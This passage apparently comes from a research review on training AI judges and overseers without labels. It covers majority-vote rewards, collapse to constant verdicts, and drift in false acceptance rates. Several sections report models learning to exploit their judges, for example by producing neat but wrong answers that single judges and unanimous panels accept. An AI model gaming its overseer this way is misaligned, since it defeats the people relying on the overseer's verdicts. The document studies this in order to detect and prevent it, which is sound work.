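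Training on one problem at a time shows that the reward rarely corrects an error directly. He and colleagues did this with 25 problems, using one of the low-entropy rewards instead of majority voting. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer that was already most likely.

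*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* explains how training can improve a model's answers to many problems even if training on a single problem rarely corrects the answer to it. Each training step adds up the changes from a batch of problems. In a batch of 64 to 128, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. A wrong label therefore does little damage unless many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

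If 100 errors each push with a strength of 1 in unrelated directions, their combined strength is about √100 = 10. If they all push in the same direction, it is 100. The useful changes share a direction, so their combined strength grows in proportion to the batch size, and unrelated errors matter relatively less in larger batches.

The paper's measurements support this. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of them. Another experiment compared the direction of the update from altered labels with that from correct labels, on a scale from 1 (the same) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). Reversing 20% of the correct labels at random left the score at about 1. Reversing the same share by response length, so that long correct answers lost their reward and short wrong ones gained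 it, reduced the score to 0.29. Reversing 31% by length reduced it to −0.13, which means the update pointed slightly away from the right direction.

Rahman and colleagues found similar tolerance for wrong labels when they replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answers. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the answers replaced. The Llama models, and Qwen on unfamiliar graph puzzles, did worse at 50% or more. The Llama models learned the wrong answers about as quickly as the right ones.

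In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, training on majority answers also corrected some errors on problems outside the training set. Of the 66 hard MATH-500 problems where the majority was initially wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 training steps. Across all 500 problems, training on majority answers raised majority accuracy from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for training on correct answers.

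The runs lasted only 26 steps, and the paper does not analyse what happened after step 20. It compares errors over nine steps, during which they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have. The collapses in other studies may therefore be compatible with its theory. Errors can cancel early in training, when the model makes different mistakes on different problems, but they all push in the same direction once it starts answering 0 to everything.

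### Remedies that only slow collapse

Several remedies change how the vote works but still rely on the model's own answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) asks each question in two wordings. In one version, described by He and colleagues, an answer earns 1 for matching the majority on each wording. In tests with three Qwen models, the accuracy of the votes dropped sharply under plain majority voting. Voting across both wordings kept it stable and ended with the highest accuracy. Using two wordings reduces the reward for errors that depend on the wording, but a model that answers 0 to both still earns the maximum of 2.

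Lin and colleagues' remedy, TTRL-Guard, uses the flip rate. It reduces the reward on problems whose majority answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips some updates after one answer has come to dominate a contested problem. In one comparison, this cut the share of problems on which Llama got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. Compared with ordinary majority voting, TTRL-Guard raised average accuracy over four tests from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama and from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Because it has no correct answers to check against, it can also slow down a correct answer that is gaining votes.

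Yang and colleagues give confident samples more weight in the vote and reduce the influence of problems on which the model gives very few distinct answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised average accuracy on three tests from 51.6% to 53.8%, compared with 78.7% with true labels. The penalty for few distinct answers would not transfer well to an overseer. It applies when the number of distinct answers is at most a tenth of the number of samples. With 32 samples, that means three or fewer, so an overseer with two possible verdicts would always be penalized.

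*Don't Peek at the Answer* keeps the majority-vote reward but trains only the reasoning tokens, not the ones that state the final answer. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, this prevents collapse to a single answer. For an overseer, this would stop training from directly making the word "accept" more likely. The reasoning could still become more lenient, because reasoning that leads to the majority verdict earns the reward.

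### Remedies that add an external anchor

In JURY-RL, 84.5% of the majority answers that the proof checker approved were correct, compared with 75.9% of those that a model judge approved. The proof checker's remaining mistakes probably arise when a model mistranslates the question into formal language, since a valid proof of the wrong statement still passes. False acceptance rates can't be calculated from these figures alone because they also depend on how many wrong answers were rejected.

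With this kind of check, unanimous agreement on 0 is no longer enough to earn the reward, and the check doesn't become more lenient as the model changes. He et al. list other examples, such as running a program against tests or checking an integral numerically.

They also count self-verification as an external reward. In their experiment, a model combined a given set of numbers to reach a target, then judged whether its own solution was correct. Around step 200, the accuracy of these verdicts fell as the model learned to exploit them, then recovered to above 50%. The training may have worked because checking arithmetic is easier than finding a solution. But the verdict still comes from the model rather than an external source, so this is closer to training a model on a judge's approval.

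An anchor can also come before the label-free training. Rahman and colleagues first fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning for 43,500 mathematics problems, keeping only examples with a correct final answer. Majority voting then improved the model's accuracy. Fine-tuning on the final solutions without the reasoning did not produce this improvement. Further pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made the improvement larger, but the fine-tuning was still needed. Because nothing outside the model checks its answers once the label-free stage begins, this remedy improves the model's starting point but does not constrain what it learns afterwards.

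For many overseer decisions, no proof checker exists. A program can check whether a branch belongs to the engineer who asked for its deletion, but not whether the engineer would have approved of deleting it. Such a check could therefore settle part of a verdict and leave the rest to the overseer's opinion.

### When the only answers are "accept" and "reject"

Majority rewards should be riskier for an overseer than for a model solving mathematics problems, because lucky hits, in which a wrong answer correctly earns 0 because it differs from a wrong majority answer, are impossible with two verdicts. If the majority accepts a bad item, every "accept" earns 1 and every "reject" earns 0, so every reward for that item is wrong. When only 37% of the majorities are right, only 37% of the rewards are right, not 92%.

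Zuo and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Across their six main models, the average gain was 24.4 points on MATH-500 and 15.4 on AIME 2024, but only 2.4 on GPQA's multiple-choice questions. The number of options may not be the main reason, since most of the models started close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

An overseer's errors are also more likely to push in the same direction. Suppose 100 items in a batch have a wrong majority verdict, and each raises or lowers the overseer's general tendency to accept by one unit. If each error were equally likely to go either way, the net change would typically be about 10 units. If wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, as they did among the judges of computer-use agents, the net change would be 50 units towards accepting. A larger batch would not remove this push. An overseer that mostly made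 wrong rejections would become stricter by the same process.

When most actions in a batch are harmless, correct votes for "accept" can add to the push toward accepting, as in the earlier example with one shared number. The experiments in this section cannot show how well a real overseer would distinguish harmless from harmful actions, because they use mathematics problems, where no single answer is right for 98% of the questions.

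An overseer with two verdicts has no neutral answer like 0. If it collapses to a constant answer, it must accept everything or reject everything. A third verdict, such as "ask a person", would provide a safer constant. But if the overseer already accepts most items, "accept" would still win most of the early votes.

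## Experiments that train judges to agree

Several research groups have trained judges to give consistent verdicts across prompts, formats or scoring methods, or to agree with other judges. Most of these judges compare two answers and pick the better one, so they never have to decide whether either is acceptable. One recent method trains a model to accept or reject single answers, and its results suggest the model became less lenient.

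### How the verdict format changes the trivial solution

A judge that rates single answers as acceptable or not can agree with itself perfectly by accepting everything. A judge that compares two answers can also be perfectly consistent by always choosing the first, as long as the order stays fixed. If the developer also shows the pair in reverse order, this second judge contradicts itself every time.

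Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this idea to build a label-free test in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. A judge compares every pair among six answers to a question, in both orders. The first score is the share of pairs for which the judge's preference changes when the order is swapped. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. The definitions allow ties, so a judge that calls every pair a tie gets a perfect score of zero on both. A judge that always prefers the longer answer also gets zero on both, because ranking by length is consistent.

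| Verdict format | A rule that always agrees with itself | What would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject one item | Accept everything, or reject everything | Items known to need different verdicts |
| Compare two answers in a fixed order | Always choose the first | Showing both orders |
| Compare in both orders, ties allowed | Always call a tie | Forbidding or limiting ties |
| Compare in both orders, no ties | Always choose the longer answer | Pairs in which the shorter answer is known to be better |

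Real judges seldom follow such extreme rules. Across the models that Feng, Wang and colleagues tested, the two scores had rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 with results on labelled benchmarks. As with the forecasting checks, though, a correlation among existing models may not hold once models are trained to improve the score.

A judge that ranks every pair correctly can still have a high false acceptance rate. If an agent proposes two harmful uploads, the judge can correctly pick the less harmful one whichever is shown first, but an overseer should block both. Gains on pairwise tests therefore do not show that a judge is safe for accept-or-reject decisions.

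### Judges that still see the answers

*Judge as A Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ConsJudge, a method that selects a judge's training data by how well its judgements agree. The judge evaluates systems that answer questions using retrieved documents. It sees a question, the correct answer and several candidate answers, and names the best and worst candidates. It does this under eight combinations of four criteria: hallucination, completeness, coherence and agreement in meaning with the correct answer. An embedding model, which turns text into vectors, then measures how similar each written judgement is to the others. Training makes the judge more likely to produce the judgement most similar to the others and less likely to produce the least similar one.

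The correct answers mattered much more than the agreement. Liu, Li and colleagues had the judge pick the best of several sampled answers, and measured how often its choice was correct:

| Version of ConsJudge | Judge based on Llama 3 8B | Judge based on Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.3% | 53.6% |
| Training judgements selected at random, not by agreement | 50.5% | 53.3% |
| Correct answer removed from the judge's prompt | 41.1% | 46.6% |

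Selecting by agreement added 1.9 points for the smaller judge and 0.3 for the larger one, while seeing the correct answer added 11.3 and 7.1. The method rewards similar wording as well as similar verdicts, so a judge could raise its agreement by giving the same generic explanation each time. The judge must always name a best and a worst answer, so it cannot accept everything, and the results do not include a false acceptance rate.

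*FairJudge* relies on correct labels even more directly. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) wanted a judge's scores for single answers to match its choices between pairs. They first fine-tuned a model on existing judgements, then trained it to prefer a stronger judge's verdicts over a weaker one's. The last stage uses what they call a "consistency reward", but according to their appendix, this reward compares each verdict with reference scores. A pairwise choice earns 2 points if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and a score for a single answer loses one point for each point of error, so a judge that was consistently wrong would earn little.

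The 8-billion-parameter FairJudge model agreed with human preferences on 76.8% of one test set, compared with 69.6% for the model it started from and 74.5% without the last training stage. Its scores for individual answers matched its pairwise choices 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6%. Yang, Feng and colleagues report an F1 score that gives equal weight to "A wins", "B wins" and "tie", so a judge that always gave the same verdict would score low. But they removed every example marked "both bad", where an overseer would have to reject both answers, from the training data. These examples made up 10.8% of the original set.

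### Agreement between two scoring methods in one model

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared two ways a language model can score answers. One prompts the model to pick the better of two answers. The other calculates how much more probable each answer is under the trained model than under an earlier reference model. When a model was trained on its own preferences in the usual way, the two methods agreed on only about half of the pairs, no better than chance.

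Self-Consistent Internal Rewards adds a loss to reduce disagreement between the two methods. When one method gives an answer a probability above 0.7, training moves the other towards that probability and also makes it more confident. The model then learns to produce preferred answers only from pairs on which both methods agree. The confidence term is meant to prevent the trivial solution of both methods always giving 0.5. The loss is also zero at 0.5, because neither method passes the threshold, but the updates push the methods away from that point.

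Averaging over both orders of the answers keeps the judge from favouring the first. A bias toward length is harder to exclude because both methods could share it, so Zhou, Guo and colleagues subtract a length penalty in later rounds. Over three rounds, Mistral 7B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. A model trained with an external reward model reached 15.9%. Despite the penalty, the average answer doubled in length, from 953 to 1,941.

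The consistency loss accounts for only part of the gain. When Zhou, Guo and colleagues left it out of the third round, the win rate was 22.7% instead of 24.9%. The method needs no human preferences during the three rounds, but the model is first fine-tuned on instructions and 2,000 examples of judging. On a labelled benchmark of answer pairs, verdicts were more accurate when the two judging methods agreed than when either was used alone. Those accuracies exclude pairs without a valid preference, such as ties, so a judge could refuse to choose without lowering its accuracy.

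### Pulling ten judges toward their average

In Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, the judges themselves do not change. Ten language models compare answers written by the same ten models. For each judge, the method turns these comparisons into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a win raises a player's rating and a loss lowers it. A small neural network then adjusts the updates in three steps:

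1. It measures how similar the two answers are to each other and to the answer the judge itself would have written.
2. From these features, it estimates each answer's chance of winning and decides how far the ratings should move.
3. Training pulls every judge's ratings towards the average of the original ratings.

The training uses no human labels. On 100 new prompts with human preferences, the spread between the judges' ratings fell by 63.4%, and their average correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812. Simply averaging the judges' original ratings gave a higher correlation, 0.89. In the published update rule, the network's estimate replaces the judge's verdict, so some of the added agreement may come from the shared network rather than better judging.

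One ablation shows agreement and accuracy moving in opposite directions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed the features that compare each answer with the judge's own, and trained with the same objective:

| Version | Spread between judges | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 194.0 | 0.651 |
| Full method | 71.0 | 0.812 |
| Without the judge's own answer | 65.6 | 0.510 |

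A developer without human labels would have chosen the last version, which had the highest agreement and the lowest accuracy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this a "false consensus" and warn that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the method may reinforce it. This result is the clearest evidence that optimising agreement between judges can make their verdicts worse, but it cannot show whether the judges were lenient, because Elo ratings are relative. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave all the predicted wins unchanged.

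### A reward model trained on its own votes

ConsistRM applies majority voting to a generative reward model, which writes a critique of two answers before choosing one. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, train it as follows:

1. The model judges the same pair eight times. Each choice of the first answer counts as −1 and each choice of the second as +1.
2. The method adds the average of these votes to the average of the pair's earlier pseudo-labels. The sign of the sum becomes the new pseudo-label.
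3. A verdict earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and −1 if it does not. If the sum is zero, the pair gives no reward.
4. Matching verdicts earn an extra 0.1 if their critiques are among the most similar to the others.

Adding past labels makes training steadier but also gives early mistakes more influence. If every earlier label for a pair was −1, eight votes for the second answer only bring the sum to zero. Over 320 training steps, the share of correct pseudo-labels rose from 80.3% to 91.5%.

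Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 70.9% to 73.5%. Training on human labels gave 72.5%, and ordinary majority voting gave 71.7%. Without the past labels, accuracy was 70.4%, slightly lower than before training.

Two details limit what this shows about label-free training. Liang, Liu and colleagues used the human labels to remove pairs that the model already judged correctly in all eight samples, which a developer without labels could not do. Also, the votes for a pair all present the two answers in the same order, so a model that always chose the second answer would earn the full answer reward. Training did not produce this behavior. On tests that require the right verdict in both orders, Qwen3-4B improved from 69.7% to 74.2% on one benchmark and from 50.0% to 56.1% on another.

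ConsistRM, like the reward model trained on ICM labels, shows that a judge can improve at comparisons without training on human verdicts. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) extends label-free training to judges of individual reasoning steps, using another model's probabilities instead of labels for the steps or the final answers. Such a judge can accept every step, so measuring how often it accepts incorrect steps would be more informative than measuring its accuracy on pairs.

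### A verifier that accepts or rejects

The experiment closest to the question of this report is CoVerRL, by Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*. One model both solves mathematics problems and judges its own solutions:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
2. The model judges solutions that give this answer as "correct" or "incorrect". If no majority of these verdicts is "correct", the method drops the problem.
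3. For the remaining problems, the model judges a solution with the rarest answer the same number of times.
4. It earns a reward for accepting the most common answer and rejecting the rarest one. It also trains on solving the problems and on revising rejected solutions.

Because the numbers are equal, a judge that always gives the same verdict earns the accuracy reward on exactly half of its judgements, so the reward doesn't favour accepting everything over rejecting everything.

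Pan and colleagues tracked the rate of false acceptances for one model during training. Their results for all three models give only overall accuracy, but one can work out a range for the false acceptance rate. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B-Base initially solved 3.8% of the problems, and 11.7% of its verdicts were right. Even if all of those correct verdicts were rejections, it rejected at most 11.7/96.2 = 12% of its wrong answers, so it accepted at least 88%. The same calculation gives these ranges:

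| Model | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 88–92% | 46–57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86–92% | 31–48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 42–46% | 10–29% |

All three verifiers therefore seem to have become much less lenient. The calculation assumes that the accuracy figures cover each model's own first attempts and that every verdict was readable. If the untrained models often gave unreadable verdicts, they accepted fewer wrong answers than the table suggests. AIME 2024 is also a small test, and the models' answers changed during training along with their verdicts.

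Overall accuracy would be misleading here. After training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base correctly judged 48.9% of its AIME answers, but rejecting every answer would have scored 90.2%. On the easier MATH-500, it reached 81.2%, compared with 69.0% for accepting every answer.

CoVerRL trains on agreement between verdicts, but it also assumes that the rarest answer is wrong, which supplies examples to reject. This assumption is usually safe in mathematics, because wrong answers vary. When the most common answer is wrong, however, the verifier learns to accept it. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this happened on about 25% of the problems early in training and 12% at the end. An overseer of agent actions has no obvious substitute for the rarest answer. If an agent asks to delete a shared branch, counting its proposals does not show which are unauthorised.

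Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, drop that assumption and use the model's own verdicts on its solutions to logic puzzles. They collect several verdicts on each solution, keep the solution only if at least a set fraction of the verdicts agree, and train the model to prefer accepted solutions over rejected ones. A verifier that accepted everything would leave no rejected solutions to pair with accepted ones, so training would stop instead of rewarding the verifier.

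One round raised the puzzle accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 31.0% to 40.7%, and three rounds raised it to 44.1%. One round with true labels reached 46.6%. The model's verdicts on the training puzzles also became more accurate after one round. Qi and colleagues report only the overall accuracy of these verdicts, so the improvement could have come from accepting more correct solutions, rejecting more wrong ones, or both.

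### The missing experiment

A study could settle the question by training an overseer to accept or reject single items, rewarding it only for agreement between its verdicts, and measuring its error rates on good and bad items separately throughout training. None of these studies does all three. They also rarely compare the overseer with a baseline that always gives the same verdict, using a realistic proportion of good and bad items.

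Even detailed results can be hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of answers that are correct. The model judge in *JURY-RL* approved 96.1% of correct answers, and 75.9% of its approvals were correct. It accepted about 31% of wrong answers if half of all answers were correct, but about 71% if the share was 70%.

The experiment would need a large set of agent actions with reliable labels. Researchers could build training sets with 50%, 10% and 2% bad actions and train a copy of the same overseer on each, rewarding it for giving the same verdict when an action's description is reworded. They would hide the labels from these copies during training and use them only to measure the copies' performance. To separate the effect of rewarding agreement from the effect of training itself, they would train other copies on correct labels, on agreement corrected for chance, and on random rewards.

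The overseer's starting lean should vary too. Prompting for caution or for tolerance could produce a strict and a lenient version of the same overseer. Before training, the researchers would sample each version's verdicts many times on every test action. They would then use the formula from the section on self-training to predict how far the false acceptance rate should move if the verdicts on each action changed independently of the others.

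At regular intervals, the experiments would measure agreement, the false acceptance rate, the share of good actions rejected, and AUROC on a fixed test set. AUROC would fall if a judge became worse at ranking good actions above bad ones, but not if only its threshold for accepting them shifted. Half the test actions can be bad, whatever the proportion in training, because error rates within each class do not depend on the base rate. With 500 bad actions, a measured false acceptance rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Every result should appear beside those of two baseline judges, one that accepts everything and one that rejects everything.

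The actions should not come from an agent that is being trained against the overseer at the same time. Otherwise, the overseer could accept more actions because they have become more persuasive, as when a model's answers became more convincing but no more correct in Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*.

The researchers could also test warning signs that need no labels. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how often a judge gives every response in a group the same reward. A judge that always returns the same verdict does this in 100% of groups. But if 2% of actions are bad and each group contains eight actions, a perfect overseer would also do it in about 85% of groups, so this measure is a much weaker warning sign when bad actions are rare.

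Comparing results across base rates of bad actions would help identify the cause of any drift. If the verdict on each action changed independently, the false acceptance rate on actions in the training set would move by the same amount at every base rate. A larger rise with 2% bad actions than with 50% would suggest that the judge was extending its many correct acceptances to bad actions. If the lenient version drifted towards acceptance and the strict one towards rejection at every base rate, the judge's initial leniency or strictness would be the more likely cause.

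## Experiments that train models on a judge's approval

As the first section explained, training a model on a judge's approval can raise the judge's false acceptance rate even if the judge never changes. The judge itself can also become more lenient, but only if training updates its weights. Some experiments use one model as both answerer and judge, so both effects can occur at once. Most judges in this section are reference-free, meaning they score an answer without seeing a correct one.

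### Which mistakes a model can exploit

Random mistakes by the judge do little harm. If a judge accepts each correct answer with probability 95% and each wrong one with probability 50%, correct answers still earn more reward on average, so training favours them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that when training compares each answer with others to the same question, the strength of this effect is proportional to the gap between the two probabilities, here 45 percentage points. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested similar error rates by training a model on randomly corrupted verdicts. With 5% false rejections, raising false acceptances from 5% to 50% lowered the best unit-test score only from 0.892 to 0.878, in one run per setting.

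Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If a judge accepts every wrong answer of a certain kind, those answers receive the same reward as correct ones and may be easier to produce. In controlled experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), systematic errors sometimes only slowed learning and sometimes made it collapse. Neither the judge's overall error rate nor its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones predicted the outcome well.

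### The self-play loop and the hidden answer check

Zhou tested whether a model learns to exploit its own mistakes as a judge. One Qwen3 model both answers and judges school mathematics problems from GSM8K:

1. The model answers each of 128 questions four times.
2. The same model judges every answer without seeing the correct one.
3. Training makes an accepted answer more likely relative to a rejected answer to the same question.
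4. The updated model starts the next round.

A separate program compared the model's answers to 1,319 test questions with the dataset's answers. Zhou kept the results hidden from both the model and the training process. Zhou also made the model answer in a short format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers to exploit.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In the run that Zhou breaks down in detail, the false acceptance rate rose from 65% to 91%, and discrimination fell from 31 points to 6.

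Training updated the weights used for both judging and answering, so Zhou also had the original, frozen model judge the new answers. On a subset of 128 questions, the frozen model's false acceptance rate rose from 65% to 89%. For the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, it rose from 44% to 93% and from 60% to 89%, respectively. The change in the answers alone can therefore explain most of the rise. The new wrong answers were neatly written and shorter than the old ones, but contained arithmetic errors.

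In another control, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones. Accuracy rose by three points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) made a similar comparison with human raters. Their false acceptance rate rose much less when the model trained on true correctness than on an imperfect reward.

The effect also appears without training. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then act as judge and select one it approved of. Selecting this way, rather than taking a single program, widened the gap between the judge's approval rate and the true pass rate on unit tests from 20 to 59 points. The pass rate itself rose only from 27% to 29%.

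### How far approval can exceed accuracy

Let a be the share of correct answers, f the false acceptance rate and r the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − r) correct answers and (1 − a)f wrong ones. Subtracting accuracy from this pass rate gives

gap = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f − a = (1 − a)f − ar.

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model had a = 0.209, f = 0.651 and r = 0.036. The formula gives 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which matches the measured pass rate (0.716) minus a (0.209).

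The gap is largest when f = 1 and r = 0, so it cannot exceed 1 − a. This bound holds for any judge because no pass rate can exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. Experiments can test how close training brings the gap to the bound. If accuracy stays roughly constant, a developer can calculate the bound in advance.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | False acceptance after training |
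|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, full reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

The effect was much smaller when the model answered accurately. On TruthfulQA, the gap stayed slightly negative, so the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted. But a small gap doesn't show that the judge is strict. With full reasoning, the gap was under nine points even though the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers. In the earlier example, where 2% of an agent's actions are harmful, the gap would be only two points even if the overseer accepted every action.

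The outcome also varied between runs. Zhou repeated the loop five times with Gemma-3-12B as both answerer and judge, changing only the random seed. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points, and the false acceptance rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. In the other two, neither rose significantly. A developer who trained only once could have missed the problem. The effect was also weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, whose false acceptance rate as a judge started at only 13%.

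### Why requiring several judges to agree did not help

If the wrong answers exploited a quirk of one judge, other judges should still reject them. To test this, Zhou had several models judge the answers from before and after training. Of these models, only the Qwen3-4B model that wrote the answers had been trained in the experiment.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Discrimination, before → after |
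|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% → 90.6% | 31.3 → 5.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 27.0 → 8.2 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 20.7 → 5.1 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 37.7 → 16.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8% → 55.2% | 31.1 → 8.6 points |

Even the panel in the last row accepted 55% of the wrong answers, barely fewer than Llama did alone. This was the lowest rate from three training runs, which averaged 65%.

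Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. An invented example shows why this weakens a panel. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent, all three would accept a wrong answer 12.5% of the time. Because they tend to accept the same ones, the figure is (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2 = 36.5%. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, it rises to 0.9³ = 72.9%.

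Zhou's proof assumes that no judge becomes less likely to accept a wrong answer as the answer becomes more plausible, and that the judges' verdicts on wrong answers are independent once plausibility is known. Under these assumptions, a panel that requires unanimity to accept will accept at least as many wrong answers as it would if the judges' errors were fully independent. The same argument shows that more plausible wrong answers are at least as likely to pass under majority voting, or any other rule in which an extra "accept" can never turn an acceptance into a rejection.

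The proof doesn't show that every panel fails. If each judge accepted only 30% of even the most plausible wrong answers, a unanimous panel of three would accept 2.7% of them. The proof also doesn't cover a judge that responds to something other than plausibility, such as the result of running a program. In Zhou's experiment, the panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after it, while three independent judges would have accepted 24% and 47%. By the end of training, the main problem was that each judge accepted too many wrong answers on its own.

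*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) trained no models but found stronger overlap in a different setting. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. On these items, the judges often saw a contradiction where there was none, and their errors were not especially lenient.

Zhou also trained the answering model on unanimous approval from the panel of three judges. On the 128-question subset, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not improve. The share accepted by a fourth judge, Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

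### Making the judge answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject if uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou then had the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate, and accept only if the two matched. This cut the false acceptance rate to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate throughout. Hiding the candidate while the judge solved the problem gave about the same result, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

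A judge that solves each problem independently of the candidate answer accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so its false acceptance rate should have been at most 7%. Under the earlier instruction it was 71.9%, which suggests that the candidate answer influenced the judge's supposedly independent solution.

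When the version with the hidden candidate served as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The remedy therefore kept the judge from becoming more lenient in practice, but the model's accuracy at mathematics stayed about the same.

The remedy works only if the judge can solve the task. On the coding problems, it reduced the gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it from 58.8 to 63.7 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The GSM8K test was especially favourable to the remedy. The same Qwen3-4B model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only 21% in the short answer format, and an overseer that much better than the model it oversees could do the task itself.

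The remedy also requires answers that a program can match. In mathematics, two independent mistakes rarely produce the same number, so the false acceptance rate was well below the ceiling. If there were only two possible answers, any mistake by the judge would match the wrong candidate, so the false acceptance rate would equal the judge's error rate. Many agent actions have no single right answer. Zhou suggests that the judge could instead commit to a scoring guide or executable tests, but did not try this.

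### Does a better judge slow the process?

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K against eight judges in 12 combinations. The judges stayed frozen, so any rise in false acceptances had to come from the answers. For each combination, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. These are the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model with six of the judges:

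| Judge | AUROC before training | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 33% → 30% |
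| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |

Judges that ranked answers better before training tended to end with fewer false acceptances, and within each family the larger judge did better. But even the best judge's false acceptance rate tripled. It accepted one answer in which the 1.5-billion-parameter model set up a sum correctly and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

No combination improved average accuracy on held-out questions by more than four points at any stage. Rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave no detectable gain for the smaller one. The smaller model's lack of improvement was therefore not specific to the judge's reward.

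Wang also asked whether judges fail sooner when they are only slightly more capable than the model they oversee. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge with the larger advantage failed sooner. In one, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had the larger advantage, but after about 26 steps it was accepting half of the wrong answers it would initially have rejected. The 7-billion-parameter judge, which oversaw a more capable model, took about 90 steps to reach that point. Twelve combinations were too few to separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of its advantage.

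Models also exploited a frozen judge faster when it was weaker in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which proposes debate as a remedy. The problem also occurs outside mathematics. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained on the approval of ordinary judges, which do not reason before scoring. Their scores from those judges rose while their scores from a stronger judge fell.

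### A calibrated reward that stayed cautious

A judge is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it rates 80% likely to be correct are correct. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics using a calibrated judge, a frozen model of about 27 billion parameters. The reward was the judge's probability that the final answer was correct.

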